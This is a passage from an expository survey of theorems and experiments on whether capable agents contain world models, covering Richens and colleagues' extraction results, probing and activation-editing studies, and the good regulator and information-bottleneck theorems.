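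Training the agents for longer reduced the error much more than increasing the depth beyond 50, which had little effect. Most of the remaining error presumably came from the agents' poor estimates, which more questioning could not improve.

These agents were model-based, although the extraction procedure had no access to their stored estimates. The experiment therefore shows that an observer can recover a model from an agent's choices alone when the agent is known to have one, but it does not test whether model-free training produces a model. Letcher and colleagues give more direct evidence about trained networks, but they used the agents' values rather than their choices.

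### Goals that end after one step

The bound in Theorem 1 is useless at depth 1, since n − 1 is zero. Richens and colleagues proved Theorem 2 to find out whether this was a weakness of the proof or a fact about myopic agents, whose only goals are of the form "be in one of these states after the next move". They showed that even if an agent chooses optimally for every such goal, its choices put no limit on any single transition probability.

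The proof starts from the fact that the agent's choices show only which action gives the best chance of reaching the named states. Any such choices would also be optimal in an environment where every action had the same effect, because all the actions would then be equally good. In that environment, the probability of any given transition could be anything from 0 to 1. On the nine-cell floor, a robot in B2 that has to be in B3 next will go east whether the move succeeds 80 per cent of the time or 30 per cent. Its choice rules out some floors, such as one where going north would work better, but doesn't determine the probability that going east succeeds.

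Richens and colleagues infer that an agent needs a world model only if its goals take several steps. This holds for the goals they define, but not in general. The earlier bets ended after one move, yet the robot's choices still determined the whole transition function to within about 0.05, because each bet compared a move with a payment of known size.

*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) makes the same distinction precise for agents that cannot see the full state of their environment. Suppose an agent must bet yes or no on whether some future observation will follow a given series of actions. An agent that expects the observation with probability 0.6 and one that expects it with probability 0.9 will both bet yes. Nayebi constructs two environments in which the best answer to every such bet is the same but the probabilities differ. The observer can estimate the probabilities by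 letting the agent choose between betting on the event and entering a lottery with a known chance of winning, and repeating the offer with K different lotteries. The average squared error in the estimates is then at most twice the agent's average regret plus 1/(4K²). With no regret and ten lotteries, the root-mean-square error is at most 0.05.

A reward-swapping test can make an agent's choice depend on the size of a probability by using either a long horizon or a comparison with known odds. Goals that require only the best next move would reveal much less, however many the test included.

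### Recovering what the agent believes

To recover the agent's own model M instead of the true dynamics, Richens and colleagues define the failure rate using success probabilities calculated in M. The agent's chance of success in M must be at least 1 − δ times the best chance possible in M. The rest of the proof is unchanged, and the procedure now returns M with the same bound on the error.

Suppose again that the robot believes moves off the ice succeed with probability 0.5, but the true probability is now 0.3. With ten tries, it will flip at k = 5. An observer watching the results will notice the robot's mistake. At k = 4 the robot commits to more than four successes, which happens only 15 per cent of the time. It could have chosen a condition that holds 85 per cent of the time. Its real failure rate on that goal is at least 0.82.

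This version assumes that the agent has a model and acts nearly consistently with it, so it cannot be evidence that the agent has one. Older representation theorems have a similar limitation. Leonard Savage's theorem shows that an agent whose preferences obey certain axioms of rationality behaves as if it were maximising expected utility under some set of beliefs. Richens and colleagues object that one may be able to assign beliefs and a utility function even to an agent that picks its actions at random, which doesn't need a model. They regard their assumptions as much weaker than Savage's, because they allow the agent to be somewhat inconsistent and need to know only which action it prefers, not how it ranks all the others.

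Other researchers have tried to infer beliefs about dynamics from behaviour for practical reasons. *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018) treated people's mistakes in control tasks as sensible actions based on mistaken beliefs about how the controls work. It estimated those beliefs from behaviour so that a machine could better infer what the person was trying to do. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) examined how well an agent's past behaviour can predict its behaviour in a new environment. It derived bounds on what an observer could predict, even assuming that a world model guides the agent.

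A mistaken choice can also come from bad planning. The robot that flips at k = 5 might believe the true figure of 0.3 but be poor at working out the chances for ten tries. Lu and colleagues show that whenever an agent does badly on a set of goals in the real environment, one can construct a false environment in which the same behaviour counts as good. An observer who assumes the agent is competent and looks for a model to match may settle on the false one. However, the guaranteed difference between the false environment and the real one can be tiny. Suppose the goals have depth 21 and a best possible chance of success of 0.65. If the agent achieves just under half of that chance, and the observer assumes a failure rate of 0.1, the theorem guarantees only that some transition probability in the false environment is wrong by about 0.007. In practice, it matters more that behaviour alone doesn't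 separate a false belief from a planning error.

### Deep goals that need little skill

Theorem 1 covers only deterministic agents in environments they can fully observe. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both restrictions and shows that simpler goals are enough.

An agent can hide some of its ignorance by choosing at random. If it tosses a fair coin to decide between "at most k" and "more than k", it succeeds half the time, which is always at least half the best possible chance. Its failure rate is then at most one half, even though its choices give no information about the environment. Cifuentes shows that an agent with a failure rate below one half must favour the likelier condition whenever the two chances are far enough apart, so an observer can look for the point where its preference changes. The guarantee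 is weaker than for a deterministic agent. With P = 0.3 and δ = 0.1, the bound is 0.34 instead of 0.15 at ten tries, and 0.07 instead of 0.05 at 100 tries.

The original goals are also unwieldy. "At most three successes in ten tries" stands for 176 different sequences of successes and failures joined by "or", and the alternative stands for the other 848. Cifuentes proves that goals with only two sequences are enough, such as a run of successes and a run of failures. Richens and colleagues used goals of this kind in their experiment. The error shrinks in proportion to (log n)/n, which is eventually faster than the general bound in Theorem 1. But for an optimal agent and P = 0.3, the new guarantee becomes tighter than the old one only at around 900 tries. The more useful gain is that the agent has to be competent at far fewer goals, all of them easier to state.

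Cifuentes proves a more surprising result about partial observability. Suppose the robot on the nine-cell floor cannot tell any cell from any other. If it is still good at the goals in the proof, its choices still reveal the transition function. After its first action, the robot can move at random, and eventually it will go east from B2 by chance. After it has done this ten times, the number of successes follows the same distribution as for a robot that walked straight back to B2 each time. Nothing penalises delay, so moving at random is an optimal way to complete the goal, and the robot may complete it without detecting that it has.

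Cifuentes remarks that these goals require real reasoning only in the first step, when the agent has to work out which condition is more likely. This matters for interpreting the claim that agents with long-horizon goals need world models. Even a goal of depth 101 in the proof requires only one well-informed choice followed by persistence, and it hardly tests skilled movement. Conversely, a robot trained to reach any cell by the shortest route may never have faced a choice that depended on how often its moves across the ice succeed. The theorem applies to that robot only if it is also competent at such choices, which only a test can establish.

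The result also depends on how Cifuentes states the goals, which refer to the true cells that the blindfolded robot cannot see. If the goals referred only to what the robot observes, and every cell looked the same, an optimal robot would need no knowledge of the floor. Cifuentes leaves open which transitions an observer could recover when the goals refer only to observations. Penalising delay might also make the theorem false, since moving at random would no longer be good enough.

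### Containing a model and using one

Richens and colleagues conclude from Theorem 1 that there is "no model-free path" to general agents. The theorem directly implies part of this, namely that the finished policy of a sufficiently competent agent must contain information about the environment's dynamics, whatever the training method. If an environment is too complicated for anyone to learn its dynamics, no agent can be reliably competent at deep goals there unless it keeps learning as it acts.

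The theorem doesn't imply that engineers have to build agents with a separate component for a model, since a model-free algorithm might be a perfectly good way to get the information into the policy. Richens and colleagues argue that the theorem removes a key motivation for model-free methods, because the agent has to learn a model anyway. That is fair if the motivation was to avoid the difficulty of learning the dynamics, but the theorem doesn't address whether model-free methods are simpler to build or work better in practice.

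The theorem also does not show that the agent uses the model encoded in its policy, and the researchers make no deeper claim about what the agent knows. The title of the conference version, *General agents need world models* (Richens, Everitt and Abel, 2025), could suggest otherwise. The other version's title has "contain" instead of "need", which is closer to what the proof establishes.

### Agents that are good on average or in places

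Real agents are usually good at most tasks and hopeless at a few, so a worst-case failure rate describes them poorly. Nayebi replaces it with average regret over all transitions and all values of k, and allows the agent to choose at random. A wrong choice adds more regret when the two conditions' chances are further apart. Suppose P is 0.3 and the robot picks the wrong condition 20 per cent of the time. At k = 2, where the chances are 0.38 and 0.62, its chance of success is only about 8 per cent lower than the best possible. At k = 0, where the chances are 0.03 and 0.97, it is about 19 per cent lower. An agent with low average regret can therefore make many mistakes when the chances are close, but it has to be right most of the time when they are far apart, which is enough to locate the flip approximately.

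Nayebi's bound has one part that shrinks in proportion to 1/√n and another proportional to the average regret. The second part doesn't shrink as the goals get deeper, an important difference from Theorem 1. An agent with low average regret may have no information about a few of the transitions, and testing it on longer series of tries won't provide that information.

Lu and colleagues deal with agents whose competence is uneven by assessing one transition at a time. For each transition, they construct goals whose best possible chance of success depends on that transition alone. If the agent performs well on those goals, they certify the transition, and their theorem bounds the error in its estimate. They report a bound of 0.67 per cent at a horizon of 100, compared with 5.31 per cent for Richens and colleagues' bound. *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (2026) reaches the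 related conclusion that an agent competent at a limited set of intended outcomes must encode a partial model covering the actions that serve them.

In one experiment, Lu and colleagues put an agent in a 625-cell maze. When they placed a key and a door at certified transitions, the agent consistently fetched the key and opened the door by a near-optimal route. But with a pen and paper at transitions that had failed certification, it behaved erratically and often got stuck in loops. Like the agents in the original experiment, this one planned with a model estimated from a random walk, so the result supports the certification method but not claims about model-free training.

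A serious limitation of the method is that the auditor can't decide whether to certify a transition without already knowing its true probability, or having a good estimate of it from a simulator or recorded data. This is why Lu and colleagues describe the procedure as an audit. A developer can use it to find where an agent's knowledge is reliable, but not to learn the dynamics of an environment that nobody has measured, which is what Richens and colleagues hoped to use capable agents for. Their procedure doesn't need these probabilities in advance, but the observer has to trust that the agent is competent at the goals in question. Checking this without knowing the dynamics means letting the agent attempt the goals many times.

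### Why changing the environment demands more

All these results keep the environment fixed and vary the goal. In 2024, Richens and Everitt proved a companion theorem about agents that face changes in the environment. According to *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026), the theorem shows that an agent with low regret across a family of interventions must have learned an approximate causal model, and Ceriscioli and Mohan extended the result to sequential decisions in 2025. A causal model records which variables influence which others, as well as how likely each outcome is.

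Richens and colleagues show that the two kinds of flexibility require different amounts of knowledge. Suppose the state of the floor includes whether B2 is icy and whether a warning lamp is lit, and both always change in the same step. The transition function gives the probability of each combination at the next step, and a robot that knows this function can plan perfectly for any goal. But the robot can't tell from these probabilities whether the ice switches on the lamp or the lamp's circuit runs a cooler that makes the ice. If someone removes the lamp, B2 stays icy in the first case and thaws in the second. A robot that has to choose the right route without first trying out the altered floor needs to know which is true.

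A transition function also leaves unanswered some questions about what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. Suppose the robot goes east from B2 and its wheels spin. Whether they would also have spun if it had gone south at that moment depends on whether the same slippery patch affects both moves, and the separate chances for east and south don't settle that. Nayebi proves that even an agent that is optimal on all the goals in the proof need not reveal the answers to such questions.

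An agent could therefore know the original transition function fully, pass every reward-swapping test, and still fail the transition-change control. Failure in the control is not evidence that the agent lacks a world model of the floor it trained on, since it may have failed only because it never had to learn what caused what.

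## The case for looking inside the network

It is hard to tell a false belief from bad planning by behaviour alone, and Richens and colleagues concede that this is a drawback of extracting a model from the policy. An agent may have a good model but plan so badly that their procedure fails to recover it, and they accept that probing the network may find it.

A network computes every choice from its activations, so the activations hold at least as much information as the choices. Researchers can record the activations to look for what the network represents and where. They can also change the activations to test whether the agent's actions depend on that representation.

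### Training and testing a probe

Suppose the robot sees the nine-cell floor through a camera, and one layer of its network has 32 units. To find out whether this layer represents which cell the robot is in, a researcher freezes the network's weights and lets the robot make several thousand moves. At each move, the researcher records the layer's 32 activations as an example and labels it with the robot's actual cell.

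A linear probe predicts the label from the numbers. It has 32 weights for each cell, multiplies each activation by its weight and adds up the results:

l_k = w_k · g

Here g is the list of activations, w_k is the list of weights for cell k, and l_k is the score for that cell. The probe predicts the cell with the highest score. Training adjusts the probe's 9 × 32 = 288 weights to make its predictions as accurate as possible, but does not change the robot's network. The researcher then tests the probe on new episodes.

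As in the Craftax experiment, the researcher also needs a comparison probe trained on the raw observation, which here is the camera image. The researcher should train another probe on a copy of the network with random weights. The results suggest that training gave the network a representation of its own only if the probe on the trained network outperforms both.

Much of the work on agents follows the pattern of a study of a language model. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a network called Othello-GPT to predict legal moves in the board game Othello from lists of moves. Its training included no reward for winning and no view of the board. Even so, a nonlinear probe of its best layer misclassified only 1.7 per cent of the board's squares, compared with 26 per cent for a network with random weights.

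Linear probes did much worse, with error rates above 20 per cent at every layer. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) credits *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) with finding a closely related representation that is linear. A probe can therefore fail even when the network contains the information, because the researcher looked for it in the wrong form.

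### When the probe does the work

A probe can also succeed by learning something the network never learned. Suppose a layer of the robot's network has one unit for each cell, and each unit is active only when the robot is in that cell. The researcher trains a linear probe to predict whether a move east would hit the outer wall. The probe gives positive weights to the units for A3, B3 and C3 and negative weights to the others, and it is always right. The labels were enough to teach the probe where the wall is, so the network may represent only the robot's position.

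*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposed a check for this. On the nine-cell floor, the researcher would toss a coin for each cell, label every visit to that cell with the result, and train a second probe of the same kind on these labels. The network cannot have learned the coin tosses, so any success must come from the probe learning the labels itself. The difference in accuracy between the real task and the control task is called selectivity. Here both probes score 100 per cent, so selectivity is zero. The first probe's perfect score is therefore no evidence that the network represents the wall, although it might.

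Hewitt and Liang developed the method for language models. Their real task was to label words as nouns, verbs and so on, and their control task gave each word a random label. Linear probes were more selective than multi-layer ones at similar accuracy, which is a good reason to prefer them.

A control task can also be a poor match for the real one. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that "love" is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb, but always has the same label in the control. The best strategy for the control is pure memorisation, which may not be how a probe succeeds at the real task.

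It helps to design the control around the suspected shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) does this for language models. Its probes predict which hidden states from a chain of reasoning work when researchers transplant them. States from early in the chain succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting a state's position. One of the controls therefore shuffles the labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes at the layers the study focuses on beat this control, by an average of 0.28 for one model and 0.26 for the other, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For the robot, the equivalent would be to shuffle the labels among visits to the same cell.

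### Maps in the memory of blind agents

The comparison with raw observations is most convincing when the agent can observe very little. *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents* (Wijmans, Savva and colleagues, 2023) used reinforcement learning to train agents to reach a given point in simulated copies of real houses. The agents sensed only how far they had moved and turned. On each step they could go forward 25 centimetres, turn ten degrees or stop. Their networks had a general-purpose memory with no component designed for maps.

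The agents reached the goal 95 per cent of the time in houses they had never entered. They scored 62.9 on a measure that combines success with path length, where always taking the shortest path scores 100. An agent with its memory cut to a single observation almost never succeeded, and performance improved as the memory grew, up to about 1,000 steps.

A linear probe of an agent's memory was 98 per cent accurate at detecting whether the agent had just hit something, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The agents had no collision sensor, so they must have inferred collisions from moves that were shorter than usual. Ten of the 3,072 units in the memory were enough for 96 per cent accuracy.

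The researchers then tested whether the memory helped with navigation. After an agent had reached its goal, they copied its final memory into a second blind agent, which they had trained to navigate with such memories, and placed it at the original starting point. The second agent scored 85 because it cut out the first agent's detours and seldom followed walls. Agents that began with an empty memory scored about 13 points less, and so did agents given the memory of an untrained network that had travelled the same route. The memory's contents therefore account for about 13 of the 22 points by which the second agent beat the first. The memory helped equally on the return journey, which a stored list of moves would not explain.

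Wijmans and colleagues also trained a network to draw a floor plan from the agent's memory. Its drawings overlapped with the true free space by 32.5 per cent on average, compared with 12.5 per cent for drawings made from an untrained agent's memory. A floor plan holds more than the agent's present state, because it shows where a step forward will succeed and where a wall will block it, which is much of a house's transition function.

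However, some of this knowledge came from the network that drew the plans. If an agent had walked along one wall, the network often drew a second wall parallel to it, as in a corridor, whether or not the agent had been near the second wall. Wijmans and colleagues accept that the network needed such patterns in house layouts to fill in places the agent hadn't visited.

The memory was also selective. Another network, used to recover the agent's past positions, made larger errors for detours that had looped back on themselves. Maps did not appear in every agent. The researchers found no conclusive evidence that a floor plan could be recovered from the memory of agents with a depth camera. An agent trained in only one house with fixed coordinates memorised the shortest paths there, then failed every time in new houses. Wijmans and colleagues suspect that agents learn to build maps only when the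 task has no easier solution.

### Changing a representation

To test whether the agent uses the information a probe reads, the researcher edits the activations and predicts what the agent should do. Suppose the robot is in C2 and the reward is in C3, so its best move is east. The researcher subtracts the probe's weights for C2 from the activations and adds the weights for A3, until the probe's output is A3. The best move from A3 is south. If the robot now goes south, its choice depends on the activations the researcher changed. The researcher also makes random edits of the same size to measure how often the robot would have gone south after any disturbance.

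Li and colleagues made edits of this kind in Othello-GPT. They adjusted the activations until the probe's output changed for one square, then compared the model's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions contained an average of 2.68 errors without the edit and 0.12 with it. The edits worked just as well for positions that legal play cannot produce.

Editing a network's activity gives better evidence of a world model when it redirects the agent's behaviour than when it only worsens it. *Embodied World Models Emerge from Navigational Task in Open-Ended Environments* (2025) reports that disturbing the most informative dimensions of a maze agent's activity sharply worsened its navigation. This suggests that those dimensions matter, but damage to almost any important part of the network would make the agent navigate worse.

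Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, redirected an agent trained by reward. The agent played Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in an eight-by-eight grid. The player cannot pull boxes, so one bad push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The agent had trained for 250 million steps with a model-free algorithm. Its network, a recurrent type called DRC, had three layers, each with 32 activations for every square of the board. Each layer updated three times before every move.

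The researchers trained one set of probes to predict the direction from which the agent would next enter a square, and another to predict the direction in which it would next push a box off that square. Both sets could also predict "never". Each probe had just 160 weights and received only the activations for a single square. On 1,000 new episodes, these probes far outperformed probes that used the raw board.

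Together, the predictions for all the squares usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets, which Bush and colleagues interpret as the agent's plan. When they made the agent wait five steps before moving, its decoded plan became more accurate as the network continued to update. They also tested copies of the agent saved during the first 50 million steps of training. The copies with better decoded plans tended to solve more additional levels when made to wait.

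The researchers then tried to make the agent follow a worse plan. They built 200 levels in which the agent could take a short or a long route to the boxes, and another 200 in which it could push a box to its target by a short or a long route. They added the probe's weights for "never" along the short route and its weights for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. An edit counted as successful only if the agent solved the level by the long route.

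| Layer edited | Agent's path: probe | Agent's path: random | Box's route: probe | Box's route: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random edits were similar in size to the real ones. For the agent's path, their success rate had a standard deviation of more than 30 percentage points across random probes, so some arbitrary edits must have worked quite often. But the real edits did much better overall, and they specified only the start of the long route, which the agent then completed itself.

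This is strong evidence that the agent uses an internal plan. It is less direct evidence of a world model, because the probes detect what the agent is going to do, not what would happen if it did something else. In some examples from Bush and colleagues, the agent appears to consider a route, find it blocked and choose another. To do this, it would need some information about where its moves lead, but the probes do not show where the network stores it.

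### Finding the transitions

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) found some of it in the weights of another Sokoban agent of the same type. Each layer's activations form 32 grids, called channels, with one number for each square of the board. They inspected all 96 channels by hand and identified 59 that hold planned routes. In one of these, a high number on a square means the agent plans to push a box right from that square.

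The network extends these routes with kernels, small blocks of weights that it applies in the same way at every square. When a push to the right is planned, one kernel activates the next square to the right, where the box would end up. Other kernels work backwards from the targets. Obstacles produce negative numbers that stop a route and can spread back along it, erasing it. The kernels encode how each action changes an object's position, and the obstacle signals mark where a move is impossible. Taufeeque and colleagues describe this as part of a learned transition model.

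Clearing the stored contents of the 59 route channels at each step reduced the agent's success rate by 57.6 per cent. Clearing the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5 per cent, and clearing 37 route channels chosen at random reduced it by 41.3 per cent. Strengthening the kernels by a factor of 1.4 enabled the agent, which had trained only on ten-by-ten boards, to solve a level on a 40-by-40 board. Routes long enough for that board had previously faded out.

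The study also shows that good probes can include information the network doesn't use. Taufeeque and colleagues edited activations to make the agent take a different action from the one it had chosen. Edits to the channels for the agent's own movement succeeded 53 per cent of the time, compared with 21 per cent for edits based on a probe. For box movements the rates were closer, at 86 and 83 per cent. They attribute the difference to the probes also giving weight to channels that correlate with the plan but do not help to produce it.

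A transition function is easy to find in a network trained on Sokoban. The game's rules are the same on every square, each move has only one possible outcome, and the network's layers have the same layout as the board. We can't infer from this how a network would encode an outcome that has a 0.8 chance of happening on ice, or whether researchers could find that encoding by inspecting a network whose layers don't match the layout of its environment.

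A more general approach is to train a probe to predict the next state from the agent's activations and a chosen action. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* reports such an experiment, with data from 800 episodes in two versions of an environment. Most moves had the same result in both versions, but moves at a fork did not. For one agent with a memory, always guessing the most common next state at the fork was wrong 46 per cent of the time, while the probe was wrong 17 per cent of the time. For an agent without a memory, the probe did no better than guessing.

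The agent's memory contained information about what would happen at the fork. But the probe was trained on real transitions from both versions, so it could have learned the transitions itself and used the memory only to tell which version the agent was in. Testing the probe on transitions left out of its training would help to show whether the memory itself encoded them. For example, a researcher might train the probe on moves from six cells of the robot's floor and test it on the other three.

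*Emergent World Representations in OpenVLA* (2025) also probes for changes of state in a model that controls robots. The paper describes the model as trained by reinforcement learning, but OpenVLA's developers trained it to imitate recorded demonstrations. The paper's results are therefore only indirect evidence about agents trained by reward.

One can also study the agent's estimate of future reward without using probes. Naderi, Akherati and Chen (2026), in *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function*, did this with a model-free agent in Crafter, the game on which Craftax is based. They edited the game state that the agent observed, not its activations. In Crafter, the player needs an iron pickaxe to collect a diamond. The researchers compared four versions of the same scene, with and without a diamond and with and without the pickaxe. They left out scenes in which the agent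 had the materials to make the pickaxe. The agent gave its highest estimate to the scene with both in 95.6 per cent of cases, compared with 25 per cent expected from random ordering. In the equivalent test for iron, which requires a stone pickaxe, the figure was 87.7 per cent.

Naderi and colleagues conclude that the agent's value function forms a world model. Their results rule out the possibility that it simply adds a bonus for every visible diamond. But the agent had received rewards for collecting diamonds, and a value function can learn that a diamond and a pickaxe together tend to precede a reward without representing what any action does. The robot's Q-learning table doesn't represent the effects of actions either.

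### The charge of circularity

Richens and colleagues make a more basic objection to interventions. An edit counts as successful if the agent then behaves as it should if the world had really changed. But Richens and Everitt had already proved that an agent that adapts well to a wide enough range of changes in its environment must have a causal world model. Richens and colleagues therefore argue that requiring consistent behaviour after an edit amounts to assuming such a model, so using that consistency to establish that the agent has one "risks circular reasoning".

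This would be a serious problem if researchers assumed that the agent would behave consistently. In the experiments above, they measured whether it did, and it might not have. The edits in the Craftax experiment failed to redirect the agent at all, and the probe-based edits of the Sokoban agent's own movements succeeded only one time in five. If only an agent with a world model could pass a test, passing would be excellent evidence of a world model.

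An agent can pass many of these tests without a world model. Suppose the robot has a table of the best action in each cell and a counter that records which cell it is in. When a researcher changes the counter from C2 to A3, the robot looks up A3 and goes south, as predicted. The edit has the same effect as moving the robot to A3, which any good policy can handle. Richens and Everitt's theorem concerns changes to how the environment works, whereas the edits to Othello-GPT's board and the Sokoban agent's plan changed the network's representation of the present state or of its plan. Success with these edits shows that the network uses those representations, but it is weaker evidence that the network has a transition function.

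The objection has more force when an edit fails, or when a researcher uses edits to work out exactly what an agent believes. To predict what the robot will do in A3, the researcher must assume that it acts sensibly on its beliefs. If the robot goes west instead, the edit may have missed the representation, or the robot may be wrong about where its moves lead from A3. Richens and colleagues need a similar assumption when they recover an agent's own model from its choices.

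A better test for a world model would be to edit the transitions without editing the state. In the Sokoban agent, a researcher could alter the kernel for pushes to the right so that it activates the square two places along instead of one, while keeping the game itself the same. If the agent relies on that kernel to predict what its pushes do, its plans should go wrong predictably, with routes to the right that skip a square.

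## When limited memory forces an agent to build a model

Limited memory is one possible reason training would put a model inside a network. Probes and edits can reveal such a model, but neither they nor the extraction theorem explain why training would produce it. Suppose an agent learns about its environment before it knows what it will have to do there, and it cannot remember everything it has seen. Under certain conditions, the smallest memory that still lets it act as well as possible is a kind of model.

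### What the good regulator theorem proves

The argument began in cybernetics, the study of control in machines and animals. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, Conant and Ashby (1970) claimed that any regulator that is as successful and simple as possible must be "isomorphic with the system being regulated", which roughly means that it has the same structure. Their examples of regulators ranged from an airport's control tower to the brain of a hunter shooting at a pheasant. They concluded that a brain that is good at keeping its owner alive must learn by forming models of its environment.

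Their mathematics supports a much more modest claim. A system's state S varies at random. The regulator responds with an action R, and S and R together determine an outcome Z. Conant and Ashby call a regulator successful if it makes the entropy of Z as small as possible. Entropy measures unpredictability in bits. A fair coin flip has an entropy of one bit, and an outcome that never varies has zero.

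Suppose a lamp is on half the time, at random, and the regulator can press its switch or leave it alone. If the regulator presses the switch whenever the lamp is on, the lamp always ends up off and the entropy is zero. A less consistent regulator might press it only three times in four when the lamp is on. The lamp then ends up off 87.5 per cent of the time, with an entropy of 0.54 bits. This regulator could lower the entropy by shifting its choices towards the outcome that is already more common, which is off.

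The proof uses the same step. If a regulator responds to one state with two actions that lead to different outcomes, it can always reduce the entropy by favouring one of them, so it isn't optimal. An optimal regulator may still choose at random between actions that lead to the same outcome, but Conant and Ashby call such a regulator unnecessarily complex. Without this randomness, the state alone determines the action, so R = h(S) for some function h, which is all the theorem proves.

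Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, writes that the theorem's original paper may have "the most misleading title and summary" he has seen on a mathematics paper. The regulator counts as a "model" because its action is a function of the system's state, but that function can be trivial. The lamp's regulator only copies its input, pressing the switch only when the lamp is on. Harwood (2025), in *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem*, notes that in some set-ups a "good" regulator may even give the same response to every input.

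Low entropy is also a strange measure of success. A regulator that always keeps the lamp on does as well as one that always keeps it off, whichever the owner prefers. In the discussion of *Fixing the Good Regulator Theorem*, a commenter imagined streets that tend to fill with rubbish. A regulator that tries to clear the rubbish but succeeds only some of the time counts as worse than one that does nothing, because doing nothing gives the same result every time. Wentworth replied that one can rewrite any problem of maximising expected utility as minimising entropy, by adding a variable that becomes more random as utility falls, but he agreed that the original proof does not work for this construction.

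The proof also assumes that the regulator has perfect information about S. Most agents have only some data X that bear on S. Wentworth first repairs this by giving the regulator X and having it maximise expected utility. The best action then depends on the data only through the posterior, P(S | X), which is the probability of each state given the data. If two sets of data lead to the same posterior, the regulator gains nothing by treating them differently. The simplest optimal regulator therefore behaves as if it had calculated the posterior and discarded the data.

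Wentworth wasn't sure whether this also held for regulators that minimise entropy, because their choices for different inputs interact. Suppose a regulator receives one of two equally likely inputs and can bring about outcome A or outcome B with certainty after either. If it brings about A after one input and B after the other, the outcome is certain given the input, but its overall entropy is one bit. Harwood proved that the result still holds for these regulators, even if the outcome depends partly on chance.

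Harwood stresses that these theorems are behavioural and not structural. They describe how a regulator's actions depend on its inputs, so a lookup table of the right actions would satisfy them.

### Remembering for an unknown game

Wentworth's main theorem says more about the inside of the agent, because it adds a stage at which the agent has to store something. The data X arrive first. The agent keeps a summary M and loses the rest. Later a second input, Y, selects the game the agent has to play, which determines how much each action is worth in each state of the system. The agent then chooses its action from M and Y alone. Wentworth proves that M must be equivalent to the posterior P(S | X) under four conditions:

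1. The agent's choices maximise expected utility.
2. Information arrives in at least two stages, and the agent must carry some of it from one stage to the next.
3. Carrying information is costly, so M contains as little as optimal play allows.
4. The possible games are varied enough that whenever two sets of data lead to different posteriors, the best way to play at least one game also differs.

The limit on what the agent can remember is called an information bottleneck. For example, suppose an agent watches nine flips of a coin whose chance of heads could be anything from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely beforehand. Someone then offers it a ticket that pays 1 if the next flip is heads. If the agent has seen k heads, the chance of another is (k + 1)/11, so it should buy the ticket at any price below that.

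If the price is always 0.5, the agent only needs to remember whether it saw at least five heads, which takes 1 bit because yes and no are equally likely. But if the price could be anything, the agent has to remember the exact count. For example, the chance of another head is 0.545 after five heads and 0.636 after six, so the agent should buy at a price of 0.6 after six heads but not after five. Every pair of consecutive counts has a price between them that separates them in this way. The ten possible counts are equally likely, so storing the count takes log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits.

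| Bets the agent may face | What it must remember | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Next flip, at a price of 0.5 | Whether it saw at least five heads | 1.0 |
| Next flip, at 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75 | Which of four ranges the count is in | 2.0 |
| Next flip, at any price | The number of heads | 3.3 |
| Next flip or any past flip, at any price | The whole sequence | 7.7 |

If the agent bets only on future flips, it doesn't need to remember the order of the nine flips. The last row of the table violates Wentworth's assumption that the value of each action depends on the system's state and not directly on the data. An agent that might have to bet on whether the third flip was heads needs to remember more than a posterior over the coin.

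The coin also illustrates both directions of the proof. Two different sequences can have the same posterior, such as five heads followed by four tails and four tails followed by five heads. The best choice in every game is then the same for both. A memory that distinguished them would store information the agent never needs, so the smallest sufficient memory does not distinguish them.

Now suppose two sequences have different posteriors, such as one with five heads and one with six. By the condition on the games, the best choices after the two sequences differ in at least one game. If M were the same for both sequences, the agent would make the same choice in that game after each, and one of those choices would be wrong. So M must differ. Therefore, for any two sets of data x and x′, M(x) = M(x′) exactly when P(S | x) = P(S | x′).

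Wentworth assumes for simplicity that each problem has only one optimal strategy. If several were equally good, an agent would need extra memory to choose different ones after sequences with the same posterior, so an agent under pressure to save memory would choose the same one.

Whether the games are varied enough depends on what the agent is supposed to be modelling. An agent that has seen no coin flips and one that has seen one head and one tail should both put the chance of heads at one half, so bets on the next flip alone can't distinguish them. But the second agent has some evidence that the coin isn't heavily biased. It should put the chance that the next two flips match at 0.6, while the first should put it at 0.667. If a ticket that pays 1 on a match costs 0.63, only the first agent should buy it. An agent therefore needs to store the posterior over the coin's bias if it may bet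 on longer runs, but a single probability is enough if it only bets on the next flip.

### The later input as an unknown reward

In a reward-swapping test, the new reward plays the role of Y. The agent gathers experience and keeps what it can before it finds out what it has to achieve.

Suppose the robot explores the nine-cell floor without knowing how slippery the ice is. If its task will always be to go from A1 to C3, it can forget everything it learned about the ice, because the route round the edge is optimal however slippery the ice is. If it may also have to go from B1 to B3, it must remember enough to judge whether crossing the ice is worthwhile. If it may have to choose between a bet that a move east from B2 will succeed and a guaranteed sum of any size, it needs a precise estimate of the chance of success. After 50 such moves with 41 successes, it needs to remember those two numbers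 but not the order of the successes, because each move off the ice is like a flip of the coin.

In this example the robot has to store information about the transition function because it didn't know that function at the start. The theorem also covers cases where the only unknown is the present state. Suppose the floor never changes, but the robot starts in an unknown cell and has to work out where it is before it receives a goal. Its smallest sufficient memory is then a posterior over the nine cells. This posterior represents only the present state, so it isn't a world model in the sense used here.

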